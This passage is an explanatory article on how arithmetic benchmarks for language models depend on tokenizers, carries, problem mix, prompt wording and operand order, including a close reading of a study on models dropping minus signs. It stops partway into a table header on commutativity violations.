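# Fair Tests of Arithmetic in Language Models: Difficulty, Operand Order, Tokenizers and Prompts

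## What an arithmetic test of a language model measures

An arithmetic test of a language model is a list of school arithmetic problems with known answers, such as 347 + 231. The tester gives the model each problem in a short prompt and calculates the percentage it answers correctly. Researchers use this percentage to compare models, to see whether some operations are harder than others, and to study how a network trained on text handles quantities. The percentages are hard to compare because they also depend on which numbers the tester used, their order, how the tokenizer split them and how the prompt was worded.

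### How a model answers 347 + 231

A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes instead of characters or quantities. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, yields one token.

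How much of a sum a model must compute in each pass depends on its tokenizer. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the example 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has a token for every whole number up to 999, so it receives four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and must produce 578 in a single pass. Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, from Alibaba and Google, have number tokens only for the ten digits, so they receive eight tokens and produce 5, 7 and 8 in three passes, with the earlier digits available to them at each pass. A random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right with either tokenizer. However, training corrects the digit-by-digit models on each digit separately, while it corrects Llama 3 only on the whole token, even if two of the three digits were right. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model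 have learned different tasks, even when trained on the same text.

Tokenizers treat numbers in three main ways. The oldest is a by-product of byte pair encoding, a method that starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, point out how haphazard the result is for numbers: 710 may get a token of its own while 711 does not. Later developers imposed a rule, either one token per digit or chunks of up to three digits counted from the left. Three neighbouring numbers show the difference:

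| Scheme | 2249 | 2250 | 2251 | Used by, for example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular pieces learned from text | 2 · 249 | 22 · 50 | 225 · 1 | GPT-3 |
| Single digits | 2 · 2 · 4 · 9 | 2 · 2 · 5 · 0 | 2 · 2 · 5 · 1 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma |
| Chunks of up to three digits | 224 · 9 | 225 · 0 | 225 · 1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 |

The field has not settled on one rule for splitting numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's open-weight models and the newer Llamas among those that use three-digit tokens. For closed models, the rule has to be inferred, which Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) did in *AI-rithmetic* from the token counts that providers report. The count rises by one for every three digits in Claude Opus 4.1 and by one for every digit in Gemini 2.5.

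Most published comparisons don't mention how the models' tokenizers split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found 11 that did. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without noting the difference. The difference may be negligible in some of those 83 papers and decisive in others, but readers can't tell which from the papers themselves.

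### Which model, which prompt, which answers count

A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests, usually in several stages. In Olmo 3, an open model family whose intermediate versions are public, the stages are imitation of good answers, then learning from preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning with a reward for answers that a program can check. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the model after each stage on the same kinds of addition problem, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step working. Only the last-stage model gained significantly from writing out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points, and its gain did not differ significantly from the first-stage model's. The comparison excludes every problem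 that a model failed to finish under either prompt. This left 383 problems for the first stage and 291 for the last, so the three results rest on somewhat different sets of problems.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before it to show a base model what kind of continuation the tester wants; Singh and Strouse used one, two, four or eight. Most tests then use greedy decoding (also called temperature 0), which removes chance by always picking the most probable next token. These settings often change together. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The base models ran with greedy decoding and a limit of 20 tokens, while the tuned ones ran with their makers' recommended settings and a limit of 500, which left room for working. A gap between the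 two versions therefore reflects these differences in settings as well as the tuning.

A test also needs a rule for what counts as correct. The usual standard is exact match, which requires every digit and the sign to be right. Digit match gives credit for each correct digit, and it can be generous. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that wrote 425.925535321 when the answer was 31415.92653582. The model's answer was too small by a factor of more than seventy, but it scored a digit match of 8 out of 13, or 62 percent. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports results on the *Number Cookbook* tasks, which include comparing and converting numbers as well as arithmetic. On the shorter numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 82.2 to 76.6 percent under exact match, but GPT-5.4 led by 89.5 to 88.2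 percent under digit match. The same reversal occurred on longer numbers.

Even exact match needs a rule for finding the answer in the reply. Bie and colleagues delete commas and then take the string of digits closest to the correct sum. If the true answer is 1234, their rule accepts "1,234" and rejects "1 234". It also accepts a reply that mentions 1234 as a possibility but gives 9999 as the final answer. They call the test lenient, but this hardly matters for long sums, since a model rarely writes a long correct number by accident.

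Carries are the main reason one sum is harder than another of the same length. In column addition, a column whose total exceeds 9 passes a 1 to the column on its left. For example, 347 + 231 has no carries, while 347 + 285 = 632 has two, because 7 + 5 = 12 and 4 + 8 + 1 = 13. Carries can be larger in multiplication, where 9 × 9 = 81 carries an 8. Carries move from right to left, but a model writes from left to right, so the first digit it writes may depend on columns it hasn't reached yet.

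A test without carries can give very different results from one with them. In *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), four base models scored between 98.5 and 100 percent on three-digit additions and subtractions chosen so that no column affected its neighbour. The paper studied how the networks process each digit position, which carries would have complicated, and used the scores only to confirm that the models could do the task. Quoting them as scores for "three-digit addition" would be misleading, because only about 13 percent of pairs of three-digit numbers add without a carry.

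### Why leave out the calculator

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that production systems commonly call tools for larger calculations. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code. It usually computed the sum with a short Python script, and it was the only system tested that did not lose much accuracy as the numbers grew. Its errors came from failing to use the tool or miscopying the tool's result.

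Researchers give several reasons for testing a model without a tool. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, argued that a model solving a word problem step by step must calculate correctly at each step, so its arithmetic sets an upper limit on its performance. Yang and colleagues give three reasons: they want to study what the model can do by itself, calling a tool for every number slows the system down, and they believe that a general intelligence must be able to handle numbers unaided. However, the limit that Yuan and colleagues describe disappears once a reliable tool does the calculations, and the claim about general intelligence is only a belief. Bie and colleagues have a more modest but stronger reason, which is that arithmetic is a convenient way to study how these systems fail. A tester can generate any number of new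 problems, knows every answer, and can change one feature of a problem while keeping the others constant. Without a tool, the score describes the network rather than the product built around it.

Word problems allow much less of this control. A model that gets one wrong may have misread the story or miscalculated, and the score does not show which. Yang and colleagues add that writers of these problems often choose convenient numbers to keep attention on the reasoning.

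The tester also has to make sure that the model isn't using a hidden tool, and its errors can help show this. When Yuan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to multiply 71,786 by 21,638, it answered 1,551,402,068. The correct product is 1,553,305,468. ChatGPT got the first three digits and the last two right but made errors in between, which a calculator would not do.

### A score is a weighted average

Suppose a tester sorts the problems of a test into strata, groups alike in a stated respect such as length or operation. The overall score is then

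accuracy = (share of stratum 1 × accuracy on stratum 1) + (share of stratum 2 × accuracy on stratum 2) + …

with the shares adding up to 1. Plain accuracy treats all items equally, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) puts it, so the weight of a stratum is simply the fraction of the problems that happen to belong to it.

Test results can depend heavily on that fraction. Suppose model A is excellent on short problems and poor on long ones, while model B performs more evenly across the two.

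| | Short problems | Long problems | Score at 80:20 short to long | Score at 50:50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 80% | 57.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 40% | 76% | 62.5% |

The models are the same in the last two columns. A leads when short problems make up more than two-thirds of the test, and B leads when they make up less. Reporting more decimal places or running more problems in the same proportions would not settle which column matters. The columns measure different things, so choosing between them requires a statement of what the test is for.

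Drawing numbers at random still gives some lengths more weight than others. Of the whole numbers from 0 to 999, 900 have three digits, 90 have two and 10 have one. If a tester draws both operands uniformly from that range, on average 81 percent of problems will have two three-digit numbers and only 1 percent will have two numbers below 100, so the test mostly measures performance on three-digit numbers. A tester can avoid this by choosing the length first and then drawing numbers of that length. Bie and colleagues did this with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 problems per task and length, and reported accuracy separately for four ranges of length.

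Earlier tests set their weights by hand. The test that Yuan and colleagues published in March 2023 has 401 problems. One is Euler's equation, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, and the rest fall into sixteen groups of 25, each defined by an operation and a size of number. Separate groups cover addition and subtraction of whole numbers within 10, 100, 1,000 and a trillion. Further groups cover negative numbers, decimals, multiplication, division, powers, long expressions with brackets, trigonometry and logarithms. Eight groups count as easy and eight as hard. An answer is right if it lies within 0.001 of the true value, which for whole numbers amounts to an exact match. Each model's headline score comes from the prompt that gave it the best result.

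The overall score depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. GPT-4 got 100 percent of the 200 easy problems, 67 percent of the 200 hard ones and Euler's equation, which makes 335 out of 401, or 83.5 percent. With four easy problems to every hard one, it would have scored about 93 percent. ChatGPT also got 100 percent of the easy problems but only 49 percent of the hard ones, so the gap between the two models could be anything from 0 to 18 points, depending on the mix. Limited access led Yuan and colleagues to test GPT-4 only on the groups in which ChatGPT had made mistakes, so they presumably credited it with the easy problems without testing it on them. Each group also has only 25 problems, so one problem moves the group's score by four points, and for a model that gets about half of them right, chance alone can move the score by some 20 points either way.

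Larger tests have less of that noise but can still be unbalanced. Bolton and colleagues built a multiplication test of 16,991 problems, divided into seven tiers by the length of the numbers. They used every possible pair of numbers for the smallest tiers and a random sample of 1,000 or 3,000 for each of the rest. Since there are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, that tier makes up 48 percent of the test. Their scores for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on the five larger tiers run from 40 percent on two-digit pairs down to 0.8 percent on three digits times four. The model's overall score on those five tiers is about 25 percent if the problems are pooled, but about 15 percent if the tier scores are averaged. The imbalance does little harm to their argument, since they were studying the kinds of error rather than ranking models, but the overall percentage means little without the list of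 tiers.

*AcuityBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's case, gives one measure of how much reweighting can change a ranking. It reports results recalculated with equal weight for each level of urgency, and with one source of cases dropped at a time. Equal weights moved at least one model by three ranks, and dropping one source moved at least one by five. Individual scores shifted by up to 13.5 points. The overall order stayed broadly the same, so a large lead may well survive a change in the mix of cases that would erase a narrow one.

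The tester makes four choices that can shift an arithmetic score or change its meaning. Difficulty covers the length of the numbers and the carries between their columns. Operand order determines whether the larger number comes first and, in subtraction, whether the answer is negative. The range of the numbers, together with the tokenizer, determines whether a model receives each number as one token or several. The prompt includes the wording around the numbers and any solved examples before them. A single group of problems in the 2023 test can mix several of these factors. For example, the group of additions and subtractions within 1,000 includes 721 − 847, whose answer is −126. The group's score does not show whether a model fails on subtraction in general or only when the answer is negative.

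## Subtraction when the answer is negative

Swapping the operands of a subtraction changes only the sign of the answer, so giving a model each problem in both orders can separate sign errors from errors in the digits. Jobanputra and colleagues tested eight base models this way. Nearly all did well when the first number was larger. When it was smaller, seven of the eight got fewer than one problem in seven right, and many of the wrong answers lacked only a minus sign.

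### The problems and the prompts

The eight models are a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Gemma-2, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 (which the paper sometimes calls Llama-3.1). The "8B" in a name such as Qwen3-8B means 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For each model, Jobanputra and colleagues drew both operands from its single-token range, the whole numbers from 0 up that its tokenizer represents as one token each. That range is 0 to 9 for Qwen3 and Gemma-2, and 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2.

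The ten digits make 100 ordered pairs (a, b). In 45 pairs a is larger than b, in 45 it is smaller, and in 10 the two are equal. The study leaves out the equal pairs and puts the remaining 90 into each of five prompt templates, which gives 450 prompts per model. The wider range has a million pairs, so the study uses a random sample of 2,000, which gives 10,000 prompts per model. Both sets contain as many problems with a larger than b as with a smaller.

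All five templates end with "\boxed{", the start of a typesetting command that draws a frame around the answer, so the model only has to write the number and close the bracket. One template is little more than the equation, and the other four also include an instruction to give only the answer.

The comparison between addition and subtraction is fair in that their operands are chosen the same way from the same range. Their answers still differ in length. Nearly half of the sums are one token longer than the operands, as in 7 + 8 = 15 for Qwen3 or 600 + 700 = 1300 for Llama-3. If anything, the extra token makes addition harder, so it can't explain why addition scored higher.

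Comparisons between families are much less reliable. Subtracting a digit from a larger digit never requires a borrow, which means taking 10 from the column to the left when the upper digit is too small. In the range up to 999, about two-thirds of the problems with a positive answer require at least one borrow. Only 100 of the million pairs in that range consist of two single digits, so the 2,000 problems for Llama-3 probably included none of the single-digit problems that Qwen3 received. If a Gemma-2 model outscores a Llama-3 model on this test, the reason may be that its problems were easier.

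The single-digit test is also small. The scores of Qwen3 and Gemma-2 on negative answers come from 45 problems in five wordings, and those problems have only nine different answers, from −1 to −9.

### The split by operand order

Without solved examples, most of the models were nearly perfect at addition and far worse at subtraction. Qwen3-8B scored almost 100 percent on addition and about 57 percent on subtraction. OLMo-2-32B scored above 99 percent on addition and about 56 percent on subtraction. Jobanputra and colleagues describe Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B as poor at both.

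Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-70B were all close to perfect on subtraction problems with positive answers, and all below 5 percent on those with negative answers. An overall score of 57 percent does not show this difference because it combines both operand orders.

The published figures for Qwen3-8B are slightly inconsistent. It got 4.4 percent of the negative-answer prompts right, or 2 of the 45 problems. Even if it got every positive answer right, its total would be 47 out of 90, or 52 percent, so a balanced set could not have produced the reported 57 percent. Adding the ten problems with equal operands, and assuming the model got them all right, gives 57 out of 100. The reported average therefore probably includes the equal pairs that Jobanputra and colleagues say they left out, though they neither confirm nor rule out this inference. Equal pairs would barely affect the average for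 OLMo-2-32B, because they make up only one in a thousand pairs in the wider range. A perfect score on positive answers and its 13.7 percent on negative ones average to 57 percent, close to the reported 56.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding, but it shows how much the overall score depends on the mix of positive and negative answers. If Qwen3-8B gets every positive answer right and 4.4 percent of the negative ones, it scores 52 percent on a balanced test, 90 percent on a test in which one answer in ten is negative, and 100 percent on a test with no negative answers.

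Researchers have often tested subtraction only on problems with positive answers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), for example, uses only problems a − b in which a is larger than b. The paper concludes that models behave similarly on subtraction and addition. That may well be true of the problems it used, but they don't show whether it is also true when the answer is negative.

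In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues also required every subtraction result to be a positive three-digit number. All four of their models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-70B, scored nearly perfectly. This test could not have detected the failures in the balanced study, where Gemma-2-9B got 1.3 percent of the single-digit subtractions with negative answers right, and Llama-3-70B got 0.2 percent of its negative-answer problems right. The two studies also used different prompts, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of sign.

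Balancing the operand order makes the failure visible, but it also makes half of the subtraction answers negative, while none of the addition answers are. The gap between the two operations therefore reflects both the operation and the sign of the answer. To separate these effects, Jobanputra and colleagues rewrote each problem as −b + a, which equals a − b but has a plus sign between its terms. The models still did well when the result was positive and badly when it was negative. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble producing a negative number as the final answer, whatever the operation.

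This result fits poorly with the same paper's claim that subtraction may be inherently harder than addition. Most of the models subtracted almost perfectly when the answer was positive, but failed at both addition and subtraction when it was negative, as in −8 + 3 and 3 − 8. Comparing addition and subtraction problems whose answers have the same sign might show little difference between the two operations.

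### The right number without its sign

Exact-match scoring counts 5 and 7 as equally wrong when the answer is −5. To tell these errors apart, Jobanputra and colleagues scored the negative-answer problems a second time, accepting the correct number with or without its minus sign. They also repeated the test with three, five and ten solved examples in the prompt, and with the instruction-tuned version of each model. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score with the minus sign required, then the score with it ignored.

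| Model | Base, no examples | Base, 3 examples | Base, 5 examples | Base, 10 examples | Instruction-tuned, no examples (sign required) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 / 24.9% | 0.0 / 92.0% | 0.0 / 95.6% | 0.0 / 99.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 / 33.8% | 0.4 / 72.9% | 0.0 / 92.0% | 0.0 / 93.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 / 33.5% | 21.9 / 85.1% | 31.5 / 87.7% | 29.3 / 86.1% | 91.4% |
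| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 / 49.1% | 1.5 / 71.8% | 1.5 / 90.7% | 0.8 / 97.5% | 99.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 / 95.6% | 19.9 / 98.6% | 19.0 / 99.1% | 18.3 / 99.0% | 99.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 / 96.6% | 5.2 / 94.0% | 5.1 / 94.5% | 3.9 / 82.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 / 36.9% | 4.4 / 93.8% | 4.9 / 96.4% | 2.2 / 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 / 72.4% | 61.8 / 80.4% | 55.1 / 90.7% | 15.1 / 88.9% | 100% |

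According to the paper, the models often compute the right number but omit the sign. This describes the two OLMo-2 models well when they are given no solved examples, since about 95 percent of their wrong answers are right if the sign is ignored. For the other six models, the figure is between 22 and 49 percent, so most of their errors must have some other cause.

Gemma-2-9B is the most extreme case. Ignoring the sign raises its score to only 24.9 percent. Nine of the 45 pairs of digits differ by exactly 1, so a program that always answered 1 would get 20 percent. If a model solves 8 − 3 but answers 3 − 8 with neither −5 nor 5, a missing minus sign doesn't explain the error. The paper doesn't break down the remaining errors, so they could be wrong numbers, stray text or answers that the scoring program failed to find.

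Solved examples removed most of the other errors, but the models still left out the minus sign. With three examples, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 36.9 to 93.8 percent when the sign was ignored, but stayed at 4.4 percent when it was required. With ten examples, Gemma-2-9B gave the right number apart from the sign in all but one of its 225 negative-answer prompts, and never got the sign right. With five examples, the missing sign accounted for 79 to 99 percent of the errors in each of the eight models, which fits the paper's summary.

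Examples helped some models with the sign but hurt in other cases. Llama-3-8B rose from 8.1 to 31.5 percent with five examples, and OLMo-2-13B rose from 3.7 to about 19 percent. Qwen3-14B, the only model that usually got the sign right without examples, fell from 64.4 to 15.1 percent with ten.

The pattern also holds for numbers longer than one token. In an appendix, Jobanputra and colleagues repeat the test with operands up to a hundred times larger, so that a number could take up to three tokens. Addition became less accurate, as they expected, but every model still did worse at subtraction. Negative answers remained harder than positive ones, and ignoring the sign still raised the scores. This is a useful check for Qwen3 and Gemma-2, whose main test used only single digits.

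### Looking for the sign inside the network

A model that gives 5 for 3 − 8 may have failed to encode that the answer is negative, or it may have encoded this and still omitted the sign. Jobanputra and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training linear probes on the final layer of three base models to predict whether the answer should be positive or negative. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

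The probes' accuracy on single-token numbers was 100 percent for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On longer numbers, it was between 99.1 and 99.9 percent for all three models. Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that the models represent the sign internally but fail to include it in the text they generate.

The first half of that conclusion needs some caution. The answer to a − b is negative exactly when a is smaller than b, and a weighted sum of a and b is enough to determine this. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* argues that networks store the values of numbers in a form that linear probes can read. If the final layer still holds both operands in that form, the probe could make the comparison itself. Its accuracy would then show that the network contains the information needed to find the sign, but not that the network has found it.

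Changing the activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar did this in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) for sign errors that instruction-tuned models made in longer calculations. They identified an activation pattern that favours writing a minus and subtracted it from late layers of the network. In Llama-3.3-70B, this reversed 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in a set of calculus problems. In Microsoft's Phi-4, where the sign is settled equally late, the same procedure reversed almost none. Being able to read the sign from activations at some point in a network is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on those activations. The subtraction study reports no such experiment on missing minus signs.

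### Could the prompts have caused it?

Some base models can write negative answers without difficulty. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested subtraction with both operands drawn at random from the same range, so almost half of the answers were negative. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 98.9 percent on numbers below 100 and 94.2 percent on numbers below 1,000. A model that always dropped the minus sign could have scored only about 50 percent. Even if every error fell on a negative answer, GPT-3 would still have got about 98 percent of the negative answers right in the first test and 88 percent in the second. On numbers below 1,000, it also scored higher on subtraction than on addition, where it got 80.2 percent.

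GPT-3 was a base model five years older than the subtraction study, and its success makes it unlikely that training on text alone leaves a model unable to produce negative numbers. The newer models may differ from GPT-3 in some relevant way, but their prompts were also different. GPT-3 was asked questions in ordinary language, while the newer models had to continue from an open "\boxed{".

One possible cause is the word "difference". The templates in the subtraction study's appendix have a placeholder for the operation, defined as "sum" or "difference". It appears between the two numbers as well as in some of the instructions, so the simplest template, taken literally, would read "3 difference 8 =", with no minus sign. In everyday English the difference between 3 and 8 is 5, so 5 would be a reasonable answer to this ambiguous question. Two of the five templates add the operation's symbol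 in brackets, which makes the intended meaning clearer. The appendix's description may also be loose, and the actual prompts may have had an ordinary minus sign between the numbers.

The −b + a test counts against this explanation. Those problems are sums, so their prompts should have contained the word "sum", which has no unsigned meaning, yet the models failed in the same way. The paper doesn't print the templates for that test, so this argument depends on an assumption about their wording.

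The few-shot results point in the same direction, with a similar gap. A solved example with a negative answer would have shown the models what "difference" meant, yet most models still omitted the sign. But Jobanputra and colleagues don't say whether any of the examples had a negative answer. If the examples were drawn at random from the balanced set, a set of ten would be all positive only about once in a thousand draws. If a fixed set of positive examples preceded every question, the models may have copied the pattern. On balance, the wording looks like a minor cause at most, but running the same problems with a plain minus sign would test this far better.

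The open bracket at the end of the prompt is a more interesting possible cause, because tokenizers often merge neighbouring punctuation marks into a single token. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) studies prompts that stop partway through what would normally be one token. Such a prompt forces a split that never occurred in training, so the model gives the rest of the token a very low probability. For example, after "natural language processin", a small Llama model gave the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002, because "processing" was always a single token in its training text.

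To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues showed models a piece of code, asked for an exact copy and supplied the beginning of the copy. When that beginning stopped inside a punctuation token, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 5 percent of cases. When they moved the cut back to the start of the token, it did so in 88 percent. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 5 to 99 percent and OLMo-2-7B's from 7 to 99 percent. Larger models were at least as vulnerable as smaller ones.

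Something similar could happen when a prompt ends with "\boxed{". Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "{-". Text containing "{-5}" would then normally begin with that token, so a separate "{" token would rarely come before a minus sign. Ending the prompt with "{" would therefore bias the model towards a digit and away from a minus sign, even if it had computed −5. Solved examples might not help, because any negative answers in them would contain the "{-" token, while the question would end with "{" alone.

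Neither paper tests this conjecture, and it depends on whether the four tokenizers have such a token. It would explain why the sign stays missing when examples correct the number, and why −b + a fails too. It would also fit the recovery of the instruction-tuned models. In chat use, a special marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the model can open its own bracket. Xu and colleagues note that this separation generally avoids the problem.

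The split-token explanation doesn't easily account for two facts. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B belong to the same family and have the same single-token range, yet without examples they got 4.4 and 64.4 percent of the negative answers right, respectively, so a split token can't fully explain the difference. Gemma's tokenizer merges punctuation much less often than the others that Xu and colleagues examined, yet the Gemma-2 models were among the worst at writing the sign. A tester could easily settle the matter by ending the prompt just before "\boxed{" and letting the model write the bracket itself.

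The published tables average over the five templates, so they can't be used to separate these causes. Qwen3-14B's 64.4 percent could mean that it wrote the minus sign about two times in three under every template, or that it nearly always did so under three templates and rarely under the other two. In the second case, the wording would matter a great deal.

### What instruction tuning changes

The instruction-tuned versions hardly have this problem. Four of the eight got every negative answer right without examples, and two more scored above 99 percent. The other two, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-32B, scored 91.4 and 88.3 percent. Llama-3-70B improved the most, from 0.2 to 99.9 percent.

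Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that the tuning data taught the models to write the minus sign. They could examine these data only for OLMo-2, whose data are public. They include three collections of mathematical problems and instructions, all containing subtractions in which a is smaller than b. This makes the explanation plausible, but the study doesn't compare models tuned with and without such problems.

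Part of the improvement may also come from the tuned models' higher output limit, which is 500 tokens rather than 20. This lets a model write that 3 is smaller than 8 before it answers, then use that comparison to choose the sign. The templates include an instruction to give only the answer, but the study doesn't report how often the tuned models followed it. Giving both versions the same limit would show how much of the improvement comes from the higher limit.

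As a control for their main experiments, Agarwal and colleagues also gave five instruction-tuned models from different families 48 subtractions each, 25 of them with negative answers. The models wrote the correct sign in 237 of 240 answers, and all three errors came from Gemma-3-27B. The prompt asked the models to show their steps and put a plus or minus in front of the result. Requiring a sign makes it easier to get the sign right, because the model can't leave out the minus. The result shows that tuned models can choose the correct sign when told to write one.

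In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues examined 49 short pieces of arithmetic in Qwen2.5-72B before and after tuning. One late layer of the base model already pushed towards a minus, even where the text contained a plus. Tuning strengthened that push by roughly half. They suspect the push comes from ordinary mathematical writing, in which negative results carry a sign and positive ones usually don't, but they haven't measured this in the training text.

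The finding that one base model favors the minus sign is compatible with the finding that another leaves it out, because the two experiments measured different choices. Agarwal and colleagues compared the minus sign with the plus sign at a place where the text had one or the other. In the subtraction study, the alternative to a minus sign was a bare digit. A model can give "−" a higher probability than "+" and still give "5" a higher probability than either.

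Tuned models still make sign errors. In the longer calculations that Agarwal and colleagues collected, mostly matrix determinants, the five models wrote 1,528 wrong signs in otherwise correct steps. In about two-thirds of these cases, the model wrote a minus instead of a plus, the reverse of the error base models made in plain subtraction.

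## Addition with the operands swapped

Addition, unlike subtraction, is commutative, which means it gives the same answer in either order. For example, 347 + 285 and 285 + 347 both equal 632. The two problems also have the same digits and carries, so if a model is more accurate in one order, the cause must be in the model rather than the arithmetic.

### A small model that does better with the longer number first

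Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, found such a difference in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They tested all 64 pairings of operand lengths from one to eight digits, with 1,000 random problems for each. Every prompt began with two solved problems of the same kind as the question. The prompt for 43 + 90, for example, began with 15 + 85 = 100 and 65 + 12 = 77.

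Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and it was higher when the longer operand came first. The gap between the two orders widened with length, except when one operand had a single digit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports that in a follow-up with three solved examples, reversing the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percent (presumably percentage points) in some cases. With 1,000 problems in each order, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points.

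The number of tokens can't explain the gap, because Gemma 2 uses one token per digit and both orders therefore have the same length. But the distance between matching digits differs. Gemma 2 also gives the space before the second number its own token, so the two units digits are four tokens apart in 12345678 + 12 and ten apart in 12 + 12345678. The same is true of the tens digits. A model may misalign digits more often when the matching digit is further back. Neither study tests this conjecture, but Bie and colleagues found that shifting one operand out of alignment is a common error even in much larger models.

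Sun and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, which carry information between token positions. They recorded each head's output on one problem, inserted it into a run on a different problem, and measured how much more probable the first problem's answer became. For problems with one single-digit operand, more heads mattered when that operand came first, and some of the influential heads in the middle layers differed between the two orders. But the accuracy gap did not widen with length on these problems, so a difference in heads alone is a poor explanation of the gap.

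In the follow-up, Sun ranked the network's roughly 79,000 connections for each of the 64 pairings by how much performance dropped without them, then grouped the pairings with similar rankings. Most longer-first and shorter-first pairings fell into separate groups. Sun argues that a model that had fully learned commutativity could swap the operands before adding and do equally well in both orders. But under a looser standard of similarity, all 64 pairings formed a single group, so the two orders rely on many of the same connections. Sun also acknowledges that different sets of connections can carry out the same procedure. The gap in accuracy is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the pairings are grouped.

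Both studies drew separate random problems for each order, so they can show that average accuracy differs, but not how often the model would get a particular pair of numbers right in one order and wrong in the other.

### Two measures of an order effect

Suppose a tester asks a model to add 100 pairs of numbers, each in both orders. The results allow two measures:

accuracy gap = (pairs right only with the longer number first − pairs right only with the shorter first) / all pairs

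disagreement = (pairs right only with the longer number first + pairs right only with the shorter first) / all pairs

Three invented models show how the measures can come apart.

| | Both orders right | Only longer-first right | Only shorter-first right | Both wrong | Accuracy in each order | Gap | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 75% / 75% | 0 points | 30% |
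| Model B | 60 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 85% / 65% | 20 points | 30% |
| Model C | 74 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 75% / 75% | 0 points | 2% |

Models A and C have the same accuracy and no accuracy gap between the two operand orders, but swapping the operands changes whether the answer is correct on 30 pairs for A and only 2 for C. These counts may understate how often a model violates commutativity, because they leave out pairs where it gives two different wrong answers.

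Some disagreement arises from random error alone. If every answer has the same independent probability p of being right, the expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), which is 18 percent at an accuracy of 90 percent and 37.5 percent at 75 percent. Model A's 30 percent could therefore occur without any effect of order. To measure the random disagreement, the tester can ask each question twice in the same order, with random sampling switched on, and count how often the two results disagree. Disagreement between the two orders is evidence that order matters only if it exceeds this rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between repeated answers to the same question prediction noise, and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

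A simpler check of the gap uses only the pairs a model gets right in one order and wrong in the other. If order doesn't affect the model's accuracy, these pairs should split like coin tosses. Model A's even split fits this, but a split at least as lopsided as model B's 25 to 5 would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tests.

### Commutativity in larger models

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, measured disagreement on a much larger set of 100,000 additions, using whole numbers from 0 to 2^64. The set includes all pairs of numbers below 100, random pairs of equal length from 3 to 20 digits, and an extra sample of large numbers. Every problem also appears with its operands swapped, making 50,000 pairs of problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working before the answer.

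The main results cover 12 leading models, but the published commutativity counts cover only seven, all open and instruction-tuned. Each model answered every problem ten times. A pair counted as a violation if the model got one order right but not the other in at least five of the ten answers. A stricter criterion required this in all ten. At temperature 0.7, the software chooses among the probable tokens partly at random. A dash marks a test that Yan and colleagues skipped because of its cost.

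| Model | Accuracy on digits | Violations, greedy, at least 5 of 10 | Violations, temperature 0.7, at least 5 of 10 | Violations, temperature 0.7, all 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
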